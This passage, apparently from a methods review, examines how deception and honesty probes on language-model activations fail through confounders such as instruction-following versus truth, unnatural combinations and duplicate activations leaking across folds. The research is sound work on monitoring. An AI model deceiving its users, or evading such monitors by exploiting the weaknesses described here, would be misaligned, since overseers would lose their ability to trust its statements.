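| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
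| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Seven of the eight probes fall below chance on the obedience test, so they tend to rate a wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful than a correct answer in the wrong ones. The last probe passes that test but ranks most answers backwards on separate prompts and on the belief test. The probes probably fail because training rewards models for being honest, so in ordinary data a false statement also breaks a rule. True statements also tend to be more likely. With separate prompts, the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs.

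Like the inverted radiographs, these tests show reliance on a confounder but do not predict accuracy in use, where truth and obedience rarely conflict so completely. But *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, reports that published deception probes often give false alarms in milder situations, when a model is openly sarcastic or is reciting or translating a line.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple true and false statements in a chat, and added questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. They included both the right and wrong answers to these questions and labeled each by whether it was true, so obedience and truth conflict in part of the training data. The new probe scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. Without the added questions, the same method scored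 0.885 with the shared prompt and 0.105 on the obedience test. The perfect scores are unsurprising because the training data target those confounders. The gain with the character prompt is better evidence because no characters appear in the training data.

### What crossing leaves uncontrolled

A crossed design controls only the factors that the researcher includes. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt, so von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain. Each added yes-or-no factor also doubles the number of combinations, so three factors need 8 sets of examples and ten need 1,024.

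Rewriting a prompt can change more than the intended factor. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of Devbunova's rewritten messages, and the standard probe at first classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice ones as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94% or 95%. The answers had partly hidden the confounding, and a different artefact could as easily have introduced confounding.

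The missing combinations may also be missing because they are unnatural. A model playing a flat-earther would not normally say that the Earth is round, so a probe might fail on that answer because it is out of place. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the "helpful assistant" prompt, where the false answer is the one out of place. Most of the earlier probes did better there than with the character's prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Out-of-place text alone therefore does not explain the failures. But a crossed set still has an unusual mix of cases. Users seldom phrase requests as benchmark questions, so the standard probe's 51% does not estimate its accuracy on real traffic.

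### A probe that grouping left unchanged

Random folds do not always overstate a probe's performance. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe on the models' activations classified whether that answer was wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUC was 0.995 with random folds and 0.996 when all versions of a problem stayed in the same fold. The two AUCs differed by at most 0.003 for all five models.

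This is because every problem appears with both a correct and an incorrect earlier answer, so recognising the problem does not reveal the label, just as recognising a person did not reveal which activity they were performing. Here, grouping confirmed that the pairing had removed this confound.

Goel and colleagues also trained the probe on four of five kinds of error, such as an answer that is off by one or ten times too large, and tested it on the fifth. The AUC was above 0.91 whichever kind they held out, so the probe had learned more than features specific to the errors it was trained on.

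Surface cues may still account for much of the result. Only 12 templates generated the 500 problems, so a held-out problem usually shares its sentence pattern with training problems. A probe on the average of the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it, had an AUC of about 0.91. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units and length are still correlated with the label. The probe was also no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53, at predicting whether the error would make the model's final answer wrong. The 0.995 is therefore a fair estimate for detecting planted errors in problems like these, but only weak evidence that a probe could flag wrong answers.

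### Identical activations in different folds

Text that looks varied can produce identical inputs for a probe. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUC of at least 0.9997.

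As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe separated these almost perfectly too, which was suspicious. Zolfaghari averages the activations over all the tokens of a response, and short or formulaic responses can have exactly the same average. Comparing the vectors bit by bit showed that identical vectors were in different folds, so the probe could match a test vector to its copy in the training set and use that copy's label.

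The remedy was to give each cluster of duplicates an identifier and keep the whole cluster in one fold. Baygin and colleagues recommend doing the same with copies and augmented versions of any record, or removing duplicates before the split. They list near-perfect nearest-neighbour matches between training and test data as the warning sign.

After the leak was fixed, the control probe still had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning on any data leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. The fine-tuned model is therefore a group with only one label, like the mouse studies that each contributed their own mutations, so the honesty probe could have scored well by recognising the model. Zolfaghari found that the direction separating the control models was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But removing the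 control direction raised the honesty probe's log-loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, by 4% to 23%, so the two signals overlap a little.

The honesty probe also failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59. The models in that experiment may have had different fine-tuning settings, which could account for part of the drop. Holding out whole fine-tuned models would test more directly whether the probe distinguishes honest from dishonest training or only one model from another. This test needs at least two honest and two dishonest versions, and Zolfaghari already has three of each for Gemma-2-2B, trained from different random seeds.
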